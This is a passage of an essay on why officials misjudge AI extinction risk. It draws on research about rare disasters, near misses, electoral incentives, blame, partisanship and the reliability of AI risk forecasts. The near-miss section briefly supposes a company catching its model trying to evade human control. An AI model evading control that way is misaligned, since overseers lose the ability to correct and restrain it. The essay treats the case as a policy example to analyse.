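Suppose a country faces a disaster with a 1 percent chance of happening each year. An official who serves for 30 years has about a 74 percent chance (0.99^30) of never seeing it. Officials who never saw it would underestimate the risk if they judged it only by what happened during their careers.

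| Disasters in 30 years | Probability | Annual risk an official would infer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 0% |
| One | 22% | 3.3% |
| Two or more | 4% | 6.7% or more |

Each of these officials reports exactly what happened, and their estimates average the correct 1 percent, so none of them is biased. Yet about three-quarters of them think there is no danger, and the rest think it is at least three times as great as it is. The complaints that officials ignore remote dangers and that they exaggerate them could therefore both be true, even if all officials reason in the same way from too few years of evidence.

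Colleagues offer less protection against this than one might hope, because officials in the same government mostly live through the same events. Doctors see different patients, so one who has met a rare reaction can tell the others. But if a disaster hasn't happened in 30 years, no official who joined within that time has seen it, and their experiences seem to confirm one another.

An official who has seen no floods during a career has some evidence that floods are rare, because the official would have noticed one. But no living official could have seen human extinction, however high the risk. Philosophers dispute how much we can infer from humanity's survival so far about the dangers it has faced. The dispute hardly matters for AI, because almost all of that history passed before anyone could build the AI systems in question.

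Governments usually learn to manage dangers by trial and error, tightening the rules after an accident. They cannot do this with a disaster that leaves nobody to tighten them. Wiener thought this inability to learn was a better argument for acting early than uncertainty, because nearly every policy involves uncertainty.

An official may be less misled by an uneventful career if an adviser states a risk over a longer period. For example, a 1 percent annual chance of a flood amounts to a 26 percent chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage. In six experiments with real stakes, Chaudhry and colleagues found that people were more willing to pay for protection when they saw the risk stated over the longer period. The effect lasted even as people made repeated decisions and learned each time whether a loss had occurred.

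AI warnings often cover long periods already. Ord's estimate of 10 percent over a century would be about 0.1 percent a year if the risk were spread evenly, or 0.4 percent over a four-year term. An official who thinks one term ahead might dismiss that. But the risk need not be spread evenly, and anyone who expects it to peak in the next decade would not divide it this way. Chaudhry and colleagues found that longer periods also make people less sensitive to the size of the probability.

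### How one mechanism could produce both errors

People also split into two groups when they know the odds. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, asked people to bid real money for insurance against losing $4. At most probabilities, the average bid was close to the expected loss. At 1 percent, where the expected loss was 4 cents, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than that. Both groups remained after the experimenters raised the loss to $40 and repeated the auction for 50 rounds.

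An average can hide a split between people who ignore a risk and people who overweight it. If half of a group bids nothing for insurance and the other half bids twice the expected loss, the average bid equals the expected loss even though nobody bid that amount. Similarly, a survey could find that legislators are moderately concerned about AI on average either because most of them are, or because half never think about extinction and the other half think about it most of the time.

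*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) found the same division with larger stakes and much smaller probabilities. People's worry explained what they would pay for protection much better than their estimates of the odds did. When the odds were vague, making the loss a thousand times more likely had almost no effect on what people would pay. *Low-probability insurance decisions* (Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas, 2002) linked the choice between paying nothing and paying a lot to people's concern rather than their judgment of the odds.

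These results fit the insurance experiments that Sunstein reviewed, in which people treated risks below some threshold as zero. They suggest that whether someone crosses the threshold depends more on concern than on estimated probability, and that probability neglect sets in once they have. A small change in how a danger strikes someone could then take them from ignoring it to overreacting, with no stage of moderate concern in between. A minister who has ignored AI risk for years might demand drastic measures within a week of beginning to worry about it.

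In the 2012 experiment, more people were willing to pay something when the odds were vague than when they were exact, and those who did pay offered more. The odds of an AI catastrophe are very vague, so this evidence suggests that the uncertainty should make officials more concerned and so less likely to ignore extinction warnings.

The two-camp pattern is a common response to small probabilities, but some insurance experiments have found more sensible behaviour. Laury, McInnes and Swarthout found in *Insurance decisions for low-probability losses* (2009) that people bought more insurance against less likely losses when the expected loss was the same, which is the opposite of neglect. In *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly told people the odds of a hurricane and the damage it would do, and had them decide on insurance over many periods. The choices of 63 percent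 of participants were consistent with the standard economic theory of rational choice.

Advisers may be able to help people use small probabilities. In experiments described by Sunstein, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman asked people about the safety of chemical plants with very different accident risks. A single comparison with the risk of dying in a car crash wasn't enough for people to tell the safer plants from the more dangerous ones. To make sense of the numbers, they needed comparisons with several familiar situations of differing probability.

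To put estimates of AI risk in context, an adviser might start by noting that an American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is roughly 1 in 100. Ord's estimate of 10 percent over a century is ten times that, and an estimate of 1 in 10,000 is a hundredth of it. The comparison helps an official understand how far apart the estimates are, but it doesn't help the official decide which to believe.

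### Near misses

A near miss is an event that would have been a disaster but for luck, such as a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that knowing about such an escape can make people think the danger is smaller and do less to protect themselves. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that the effect appeared among professional risk experts as well as the general public.

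How people interpret a near miss affects whether they prepare for the next disaster. In an article on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, the researchers distinguish "resilient" near misses, which make people feel that their defences work, from "vulnerable" ones, which make them feel how close they came to harm. The same storm can be either, depending on how it is described. People who hear that an earlier hurricane passed without doing harm are less likely to prepare for the next one than people who hear nothing about the earlier hurricane or people who also hear a striking detail of the harm it nearly caused.

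In a 2008 paper, Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped some checks. Participants rated the manager about as highly when the mission escaped failure only by luck as when it succeeded without trouble.

Pieces of foam had come off the space shuttle's fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster, and NASA managers gradually came to see this as a maintenance problem. They had data on every launch and engineers to analyse it, but they still treated past luck as evidence of safety. In 2003 a piece of foam broke a hole in the wing of the shuttle *Columbia*, and all seven astronauts died during re-entry.

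A near miss with AI would be at least as easy to misread. If a company finds that its model has tried to evade human control and stops it, one official may conclude that the safeguards work and another that they nearly failed. Both could cite the AI incidents of 2026 that ended without lasting harm. To decide who is right, they would need to know whether the safeguards would have worked against a more capable model, and they may not be able to learn that from the incident.

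### The number of deaths

Even an official who accepts the probability may not give enough weight to the size of the loss. Yudkowsky described a study in which people said how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In another study, when the expected deaths from contaminated drinking water rose 600-fold, the amount people would pay rose only about fourfold.

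Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) asked British and American participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people thought extinction was bad and that humanity should try to prevent it. But fewer than a quarter of the participants in the basic version of the study thought the step from 80 to 100 percent was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80 percent.

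Judging the loss of 80 percent of humanity to be worse than the loss of the remaining 20 percent isn't a mistake in arithmetic, since four times as many people die. Losing the last 20 percent is much worse only if one counts the future generations who would never live. When study participants were told that humanity would otherwise have a long and very good future, about three-quarters judged that final loss to be the worse one. So people can care about what makes extinction different, but many don't think of it unprompted. An official who doesn't may treat extinction as one more large disaster, like a pandemic or a war.

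People may also care less about a loss that everyone shares. Manghi and Di Cagno (2026), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, asked participants how much they would pay to remove a small chance of a catastrophic loss. Participants offered less when others faced the loss too, even though their own odds and potential loss were the same. The losses were hypothetical sums of money, so this is only weak evidence about death, but it may still be relevant to extinction, a risk that everyone shares.

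### Whether a written warning should have the opposite effect

Taken by itself, the Haifa experiment on the description-experience gap supports this view only for officials who have never heard a figure for the risk. A warning that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone is a description, and on Tversky and Kahneman's curve, people give a stated 10 percent about the weight of 17 percent. Officials who read the figure and believe it would probably worry too much, as the students in Haifa did when they read the odds on a screen.

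Defenders of the view can reply that officials keep learning from experience after they read a report. When people choose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, they prefer the sure loss at first but switch to the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds. Officials who read an extinction warning and then watch companies release one model after another without catastrophe are in a similar position. Each release is another round in which nothing happens, even if the newer models are more dangerous. However, the experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues show that a well-chosen figure can keep its influence through repeated experience, so this shift isn't inevitable.

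Another reply, based on Weber's argument, is that people may give a written probability plenty of weight when they could lose a few dollars, which anybody can imagine, but not when the outcome is too abstract to worry about. That would explain why an official could repeat the 10 percent figure accurately and do nothing. This explanation is also hard to reconcile with the view that vivid worst cases make officials overreact.

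It is also unclear whether research on students and householders applies to officials. *The future of decisions from experience* (Olschewski et al., 2023) notes that most experiments on learning from experience use a simplified task, in which people choose repeatedly between two options after seeing samples of numbers. Insurance buyers face real disasters, but they spend their own money and usually decide alone, whereas a minister has advisers, written analyses and a duty to explain the decision. Researchers have run far fewer experiments on politicians and emergency managers than on students.

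Some of these differences should make officials pay more attention to probability. In an experiment reported in Tyszka and Zielonka's book on flood risks, Michailova, Tyszka and Gawryluk told people about a house threatened by mudslides and let them ask whatever they liked before deciding whether to move. People asked more about probabilities when their lives were at stake than when only the house was. Their chapter also cites research in which people who had to justify their choices, as officials often do, showed more interest in probabilities, since a number makes a good justification.

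The most common questions were about the consequences, followed by ways to reduce the danger, and then probability. Earlier research had found that people show little interest in probabilities when they think they can control the threat. Officials may well think they can control AI, because they can pass laws. If so, an official who never asks about the odds of extinction may simply be more interested in what can be done.

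Expert organisations can still ignore a rare danger. *High Stakes Decision Making*, a review of research on rare and costly events, gives the example of the chemical industry before 1984, when a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Firms had judged the chance of such an accident too low to worry about. The case does not show that lack of experience with such accidents was to blame, because the firms may have had financial reasons to judge the chance so low. Politicians may similarly neglect a danger because voters rarely reward preparation.

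Officials can act on a disaster without precedent, as they did with asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, yet in 1998 NASA set out to find 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years. It may have helped that the danger had become easier to imagine in 1994, when astronomers watched fragments of a comet leave dark marks on Jupiter, some as large as the Earth. The search was also cheap and had few opponents. Strict controls on AI would cost far more and would face rich opponents, so if officials failed to adopt them, that would be weaker evidence that they could not imagine the disaster.

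### False alarms

An official who dismisses an extinction warning may be remembering earlier warnings rather than failing to imagine the disaster. In 1976 a soldier in New Jersey died of swine flu, and experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, a small number of them developed a rare form of paralysis, and the pandemic never came. There have been smaller alarms about AI. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating program, because it feared misuse. It released the full version nine months later and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

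It is reasonable to judge a warner partly by past warnings that no disaster followed, but how much these should count depends on how likely the warner said disaster was. Suppose an official thinks a warner is equally likely to give accurate probabilities or to warn of imaginary dangers. The warner says that something has a 10 percent chance of happening, and it doesn't happen. The official should now put the chance that the warner is accurate at 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or 47 percent, only slightly below the original 50. After ten such warnings about separate dangers, none followed by disaster, the figure falls to about 26 percent. If the warner had said that disaster was certain, a single failure would have been enough to show that the warner's probabilities were not accurate.

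People who remember only that the expert warned of disaster and nothing happened will lose confidence in the expert much faster than a 10 percent forecast warrants, because they treat the forecast as a promise. The error resembles availability bias, since failed warnings come to mind more easily than the stated odds. An official can correct for it by writing down what each warner said, with the probability and the date, and checking the list later.

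A list of past warnings is more useful for some dangers than for others. If an adviser warns of ten floods and two arrive, the official learns something about the adviser's judgment. But every past warning of extinction that an official can look up has failed to come true, because nobody would be left to look up one that had. This would be so whether the people who gave the warnings judged the odds well or badly.

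## The view that incentives and loyalties explain more than bias

An official could judge the risk from AI perfectly and still ignore it, because holding office has its own rewards and punishments. Suppose a legislator believes there is a 1 percent chance of a serious AI disaster before the next election, and that a testing law would prevent it. If the disaster happened, voters would blame the legislator for doing nothing, and the legislator would lose 30 percentage points of the vote. Supporting the law would anger employers and donors, and the legislator would certainly lose 2 points. Opposing it would lose 0.3 points on average, so a legislator who cares only about re-election will vote against it. If the chance of disaster were 10 percent, opposing the law would lose 3 points on average, and the same legislator would vote for it.

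This legislator has judged the odds correctly, but votes are a poor measure of the harm, and better information about AI would not fix that.

### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) looked for such rewards in American elections. For almost every US county, they collected the results of five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, the damage from natural disasters, and federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparation, such as flood defences. Then they tested whether the president's party did better in a county when either kind of spending rose, allowing for the county's usual leanings and the national result that year.

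Disaster relief won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person in a county was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparation had no detectable effect on votes, but it reduced damage. They estimated that spending 1 percent more on preparation, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage by 0.105 percent in the next four-year election cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the saving was about $49 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. When they included later cycles and deducted for interest and wear on the defences, a dollar of preparation was worth about $15.

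On these figures, a president could spend $27,000 on relief and gain one vote, or spend it on preparation and prevent about $400,000 of damage but gain no votes. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparation. The $15 of damage prevented per dollar is an average, and Healy and Malhotra expected the next project to return less, since governments probably begin with the most urgent ones, but it could return far less and still be worth building.

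Voters don't seem to ignore preparation just because its benefits come under a later president. They gave no more credit for projects that began and ended within a single term, and larger projects did no better. Who received the money seemed to matter more. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief for shared needs such as clearing debris. Almost all preparation is shared, so we can't tell from the data whether voters would reward preparation money paid to individuals. Reducing the risk of human extinction would benefit everyone, without a direct payment to any voter.

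Other researchers doubt that voters are so indifferent. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69 percent would put prevention ahead of relief and 20 percent would do the opposite. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. Support held up after people read arguments for relief, and respondents favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. The researchers also found that real ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as measures on other subjects.

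Both findings could be true. The researchers told people in the survey what each imaginary governor had spent. In a real election, voters have to find this out for themselves, and prevented floods don't make the news. Healy and Malhotra found a hint that publicity helps. In the late 1990s the US disaster agency, FEMA, gave grants to 57 communities through Project Impact, a programme that involved local businesses and community leaders. From 1996 to 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to them in those counties than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties might explain this.

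Officials may also misjudge their voters. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (2022). According to Gilens and colleagues, the results showed that legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Such an official may understand the risk of floods well but neglect to prepare for them because of a mistaken belief about voters.

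### Blame

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore keep awkward subjects off the agenda, pass decisions to someone else, or wait and join the popular side. A minister who receives an extinction warning can refer it to an expert panel, which is about equally convenient whether the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent.

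Fear of blame can produce too much action as well as too little. Michael Brown resigned as head of FEMA two weeks after Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, amid anger at how little the agency had done. David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control, recommended the 1976 swine flu vaccinations for a pandemic that never came, and lost his job a few months after the campaign ended. After a disaster, the public blames officials who did too little, but before a first disaster, an official is more likely to get into trouble for spending money on a threat that never materializes.

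In *A policy maker's dilemma*, McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) found that people's blame for a terrorist attack depended on how severe and upsetting it was, and hardly at all on how likely it had been. Drawing attention to an attack's likelihood beforehand changed what people wanted the government to spend money on, but pointing out afterwards that the attack had been unlikely did not reduce the blame. An official who sensibly puts money into preventing the likeliest attacks can therefore still expect blame if an unlikely one succeeds. The Soufan Center complained in a security briefing, *The Value of an Analytic Imagination* (2012), that policymakers and analysts too often do better by being alarmist and wrong than by being thoughtful and wrong.

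Fear of blame should push officials to overreact to terrorism, which the public has seen. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so for now the same fear encourages officials to wait. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to blame them. An official who cared only about blame would work on AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud, whose victims can vote, and would pay no more attention to extinction even if it became more likely.

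A legislator who expects AI to kill everyone has a selfish reason to act that is absent when a flood threatens only other people, but the reason is weak because one legislator can do little about the risk. If a law would cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and one legislator's vote has a 1 in 100 chance of deciding whether it passes, voting for it lowers the legislator's own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. That is about the risk an average American faces from a month of road traffic, and few politicians would give up a career to avoid it.

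### Biased officials with biased voters

Viscusi and Gayer (2015), in *Behavioral Public Choice*, treat bias and incentives as parts of a single problem. Officials have the same psychological limits as other people. They also answer to voters who have those limits, and to interest groups that may exploit them. Economists often overlook officials' own limits. Viscusi and Gayer cite a review of behavioural economics articles that recommended government action to protect people from their own mistakes. The review found that 95.5 percent of these articles contained no analysis of policymakers' abilities.

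Viscusi and Gayer give a reason to expect officials to make more errors than private citizens. Someone who misjudges a danger in their own life usually suffers the consequences, and so has a reason to learn more. A regulator who misjudges a danger to others usually suffers much less. A small group with a lot to lose from a policy may also have more influence than a large public in which each person gains a little. Viscusi and Gayer conclude that governments should be cautious about regulating to correct people's biases. Their reasoning can equally explain too little regulation, if the small group is an industry that opposes being regulated.

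### What a danger means to a group

Loyalty can shape an official's beliefs as well as votes. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein blamed much public alarm on psychological error and proposed giving more power to expert agencies that politicians could not easily influence. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied in *Fear of Democracy* (2005) that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of their group. Someone who admires free enterprise, for example, has a reason to doubt any danger whose obvious remedy is to restrict business. They thought this explained better than Sunstein's account why the public splits into camps over a risk and why experts disagree. A bias that everyone shares should push everyone in roughly the same direction.

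In *Misfearing* (2006), Sunstein answered that this tendency, which Kahan and colleagues called cultural cognition, is itself a product of limited rationality. People absorb beliefs from those around them, and those beliefs can be false. Sunstein agreed that officials should respect citizens' values, but he didn't think it was undemocratic to ignore their factual errors. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006), Kahan and Slovic responded that worldviews pervade experts' judgments too. If so, handing a decision to experts may only change whose values count. This matters for AI because experts disagree, so a government that wants their advice must first choose among them.

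If people follow their group because they don't think hard enough, those who reason most carefully should be the least divided. In the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), Kahan reported several surveys in which the people who scored highest on measures of careful reasoning were instead the most polarised on climate change, fracking and the carrying of concealed handguns. He concluded that they were using their ability to defend their group's position. The surveys alone don't prove this, because careful reasoners may also follow more partisan news, but Kahan's team also ran experiments to test the idea.

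Such reasoning has a sort of logic. A citizen's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but an opinion their own side rejects can lose them friends. A politician with such an opinion can lose a party's nomination. If Kahan is right, and the parties take opposing sides on AI, clever officials might disagree more after reading careful briefings.

### Reasons to discount a warning about AI

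Rivalry with China can lead an official to race ahead despite taking extinction seriously. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent if the United States and China both race to build more powerful AI, 9 percent if only one does, and 1 percent if neither does. An American official considers falling behind China as bad as a 5 percent chance of extinction. Slowing down alone would reduce the risk by 1 percentage point but do as much harm as adding 5, so the official prefers to race. If all three risks rose or fell in proportion, the official would still prefer to race until the risk from a two-way race reached 50 percent, when slowing down alone would break even.

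The official is thinking about how little one country can change the probability, though an observer could easily mistake this position for probability neglect. An enforceable agreement with China would cut the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent and leave neither country behind, so the official should be eager for one. An official who says that rivalry forces the country to race but shows no interest in an agreement either expects China to cheat or has some other reason for opposing limits on AI.

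The Trump administration's July 2025 AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, promised to remove regulations that slowed AI companies. It also called for the government to test advanced models for national security risks and support research on controlling AI. That combination makes sense for officials who worry about AI but worry more about losing to China, since testing and research need not slow a country down much. It would also suit officials who doubt extinction warnings entirely and worry about weapons and hackers instead.

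Industry gives officials another reason to discount warnings. In August 2025 technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups with more than $100 million, to back candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Whatever they thought of the risk, other legislators could see that supporting such a bill might draw well-funded opposition.

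The public mostly wants more regulation than the industry does. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely US voters, in which 65 percent wanted the government to require a review of the most capable models and 22 percent preferred a voluntary review. An official who opposes compulsory review is therefore not simply following the majority, and Viscusi and Gayer's point about small groups with large stakes may explain why. But the poll doesn't show that anyone would change their vote over the issue. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that voters can approve of a precaution without giving credit to the politician who takes it.

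So far, American voters' views on AI seem to depend less on party than one might expect. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The AI Policy Institute's poll found similarly small gaps on questions more closely related to extinction.

| Proposal | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
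|---|---|---|
| Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI | 87% | 82% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can control it | 84% | 83% |
| The government should test the most capable models for national security risks | 56% | 65% |
| The US should control exports of AI to adversaries | 61% | 72% |

The first two questions asked people whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement, which tends to raise agreement, so the similarity between the parties is more informative than the high totals. The parties differ most on export controls, which more Republicans than Democrats support. International cooperation had the support of 55 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans. So an AI policy may appeal more to Republican voters if officials present it as protection against a foreign rival than if they present it as international cooperation.

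Politicians have also crossed party lines. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure meant to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. Many of the objections concerned children, musicians and the powers of the states, so the vote is weak evidence of what senators thought about the risk of extinction.

Agreement between the parties may not last. In the late 1990s, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup that global warming had begun to have effects, but ten years later the gap was more than 30 points. Parts of the AI debate had already become partisan by 2024, when Republicans promised in their platform to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which they said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Kahan's theory would predict this kind of objection, since it concerns whose values the order served.

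### Telling incentives from bias

If incentives keep officials quiet, some should admit in private, or after leaving office, to fears they would not express in public. Availability and probability neglect give no reason to expect this, because an official who can't imagine a disaster has no fear to hide. For example, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, disclosed in 1983 that he had privately urged Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first. NATO's public policy was to threaten first use if it was losing a conventional war. McNamara's silence can't have come from a failure to grasp the danger. He may have kept quiet because speaking openly could have weakened the threat that was supposed to deter a Soviet attack, rather than out of concern for his career.

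Former officials who announce that AI frightens them are harder to interpret. They may have been frightened all along, or they may have changed their minds as AI improved. Some will have a financial motive, such as promoting a book. A memo or diary from their time in office would be much better evidence than a later interview.

Another test is whether policy changes after elections when the evidence has not. Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the most powerful AI models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, six months after the Republican platform had promised to repeal it, although nobody had shown in the meantime that AI had become safer. The repeal may reflect party loyalty more than evidence, but elections also bring in people with different beliefs, and the new officials may sincerely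 have thought the risk was small or the order useless. Stronger evidence of party loyalty would be the same politicians changing their estimates of the risk when their party changed its position.

Comparing how legislators vote before and after they decide to retire is a cleaner test, because the person stays the same. If legislators oppose AI safety laws because they fear losing their seats, some should start supporting such laws once they decide not to stand again. A legislator who finds extinction hard to imagine won't find it any easier after announcing retirement. Even so, retirement doesn't remove every incentive, since a retiring legislator may hope to work for an AI company.

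Sometimes bias and incentives predict the same behaviour. In January 2005, experts called the levees in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The state legislature then put a measure to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control on the ballot, and 64 percent of voters approved it in 2006. Legislators may have acted because Katrina made a flood easier for them to imagine, or because they noticed that it had done so for voters. The Bush administration's selective use of the one percent doctrine could likewise reflect either bias or incentives.

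Incentives can also change what officials believe. An official whose party, donors and career all favour rapid AI development may avoid reading the warnings, hear mostly from people who dismiss them, and come to believe the risk is negligible. In an anonymous survey, this official would sincerely give a very low estimate of the risk, and so would a colleague who faced no such pressures but could not imagine a disaster without precedent.

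## The view that officials are right to distrust the probabilities

An official who dismisses a 10 percent chance of extinction may have a better reason than party loyalty or a poor imagination. Neglecting a probability is an error only if the probability is worth using. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of two computer scientists who announce an 80 percent chance that aliens will land within ten years. A minister would want to see their evidence before doing anything, and Narayanan and Kapoor think officials should treat the published figures for AI the same way. They accept such forecasts for research and private decisions but object to governments relying on them.

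### Why the numbers are hard to justify

Most risk figures, such as those for house fires, come from counting past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. Even an unusual political event, such as Greece leaving the euro, has rough precedents in other countries that quit treaties or changed currency. For AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone can build AI far more capable than people, or whether people would lose control of it, which are the main points in dispute.

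A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can estimate how often much larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters predict when AI will be as capable as a person by assuming it will need about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it has no bearing on whether people could control such an AI.

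The only remaining basis for the probabilities is personal judgment. We sometimes trust judgment that people can't explain because they have been right before. But predicting elections well doesn't show that someone can predict events that are nothing like elections, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even with a long record, we couldn't tell whether a forecaster exaggerates very small probabilities.

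In one thought experiment, two forecasters predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. One always gives the correct probability. The other does too, except that this forecaster never goes below 1 percent, and so gives a one-in-a-million event 10,000 times its true probability. Under a common scoring rule, based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of scoring higher. The two differ on only 1 event in 100, and the resulting difference in their scores is small compared with the effect of luck.

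That total assumes they answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, luck would affect both alike, and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough. About a thousand would be enough if every event had a true probability below 1 percent. This is still a lot of questions, but the problem looks less hopeless.

Higher estimates are easier to check. If a forecaster gives 10 percent to each of 30 unrelated events and none of them happens, either the forecaster exaggerates or an outcome with a 4 percent chance (0.9^30) has occurred. Scoring can therefore identify people who habitually say 10 percent when they should say one in a million, but it can't show that someone who is accurate about those 30 events is also accurate about extinction. So the main problem with using track records to judge a 10 percent estimate of extinction is again the lack of a reference class.

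Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives unsure forecasters a reason to choose the top of their range. It imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, but hardly any on someone who says 1 percent when the true probability is far lower.

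### What a government has to be able to explain

Even a good hunch may be a poor basis for a law. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and run, the companies can fairly ask where the 10 percent estimate came from. Officials who answer that some experts feel that way have not given much of a reason.

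In *AI as Normal Technology* the following year, Narayanan and Kapoor called a risk speculative if we don't know whether it is really zero and further research could tell us. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and later measurements settled the matter. They do not count nuclear war as speculative, because the uncertainty is about how the future will unfold and more observation is unlikely to remove it. They do count an AI catastrophe caused by systems pursuing the wrong goals. For speculative risks they recommend research and measures that would be useful whether or not the risk is real, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

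By May 2026 they were writing more about the policies than the probabilities. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call a measure extraordinary if it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated a harm, burdens people who would not cause the harm, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be, but they do not rule such measures out. They regard voluntary commitments to test models before release as fairly mild, and concede that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. But they expect rivals to match the leading models within months, so they would rather put the effort into defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. The essay is mostly about criminals and terrorists misusing AI, and it adds little to their earlier case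 about extinction.

### Doubt in both directions

A reader who commented on the 2024 essay asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to make extinction more probable. They had partly answered this in a footnote, where they argued that people who want to restrict freedom must justify their numbers, so possible overestimates need more scrutiny than possible underestimates.

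That is a reasonable principle about how governments should treat citizens, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low. An official who accepts everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about the forecasts should conclude that the probability is unknown. Calling the risk negligible is also an estimate, and it has no better reference class than the other estimates do.

Their standard may also exclude too much. Governments have no long record of wars between nuclear powers and no theory that gives the odds of one, yet they have spent decades negotiating treaties to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that nobody doubts nuclear weapons could kill millions of people, but then the treaties rest on the known possibility of a disaster, and officials never needed a well-founded probability. Calling a risk speculative also doesn't show that it can wait. Astronomers kept watching YR4 even though its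 true chance of impact might have been zero. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, disputes that speculative risks can form a separate, lower-priority category.

Narayanan and Kapoor want officials to stop using numerical probabilities for extinction. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman give a reason to keep them, in comments published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. In their research on geopolitical forecasts, replacing numbers with phrases such as "unlikely" made the forecasts less accurate, and Friedman said that precision helped most with very rare events. Those forecasters were predicting kinds of events that have happened before, so the finding supports using numbers in general more strongly than it supports using them for extinction.

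Another reader of the 2024 essay noticed a problem that would remain even if the forecasters were excellent. Astronomers can calculate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. It is hard to say what doing nothing would mean for AI, because companies already try to make their products controllable. A forecaster's 3 percent therefore includes a guess about what companies and governments will do. One person might say 3 percent because AI seems fairly harmless, and another because strict laws seem likely. An official deciding on a law needs separate estimates of the risk with it and without it, which the 3 percent does not provide.

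Forecasters are only beginning to get good at such questions. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear how well they do on conditional questions, which ask what would follow if something else happened.

### Experts, superforecasters and their later record

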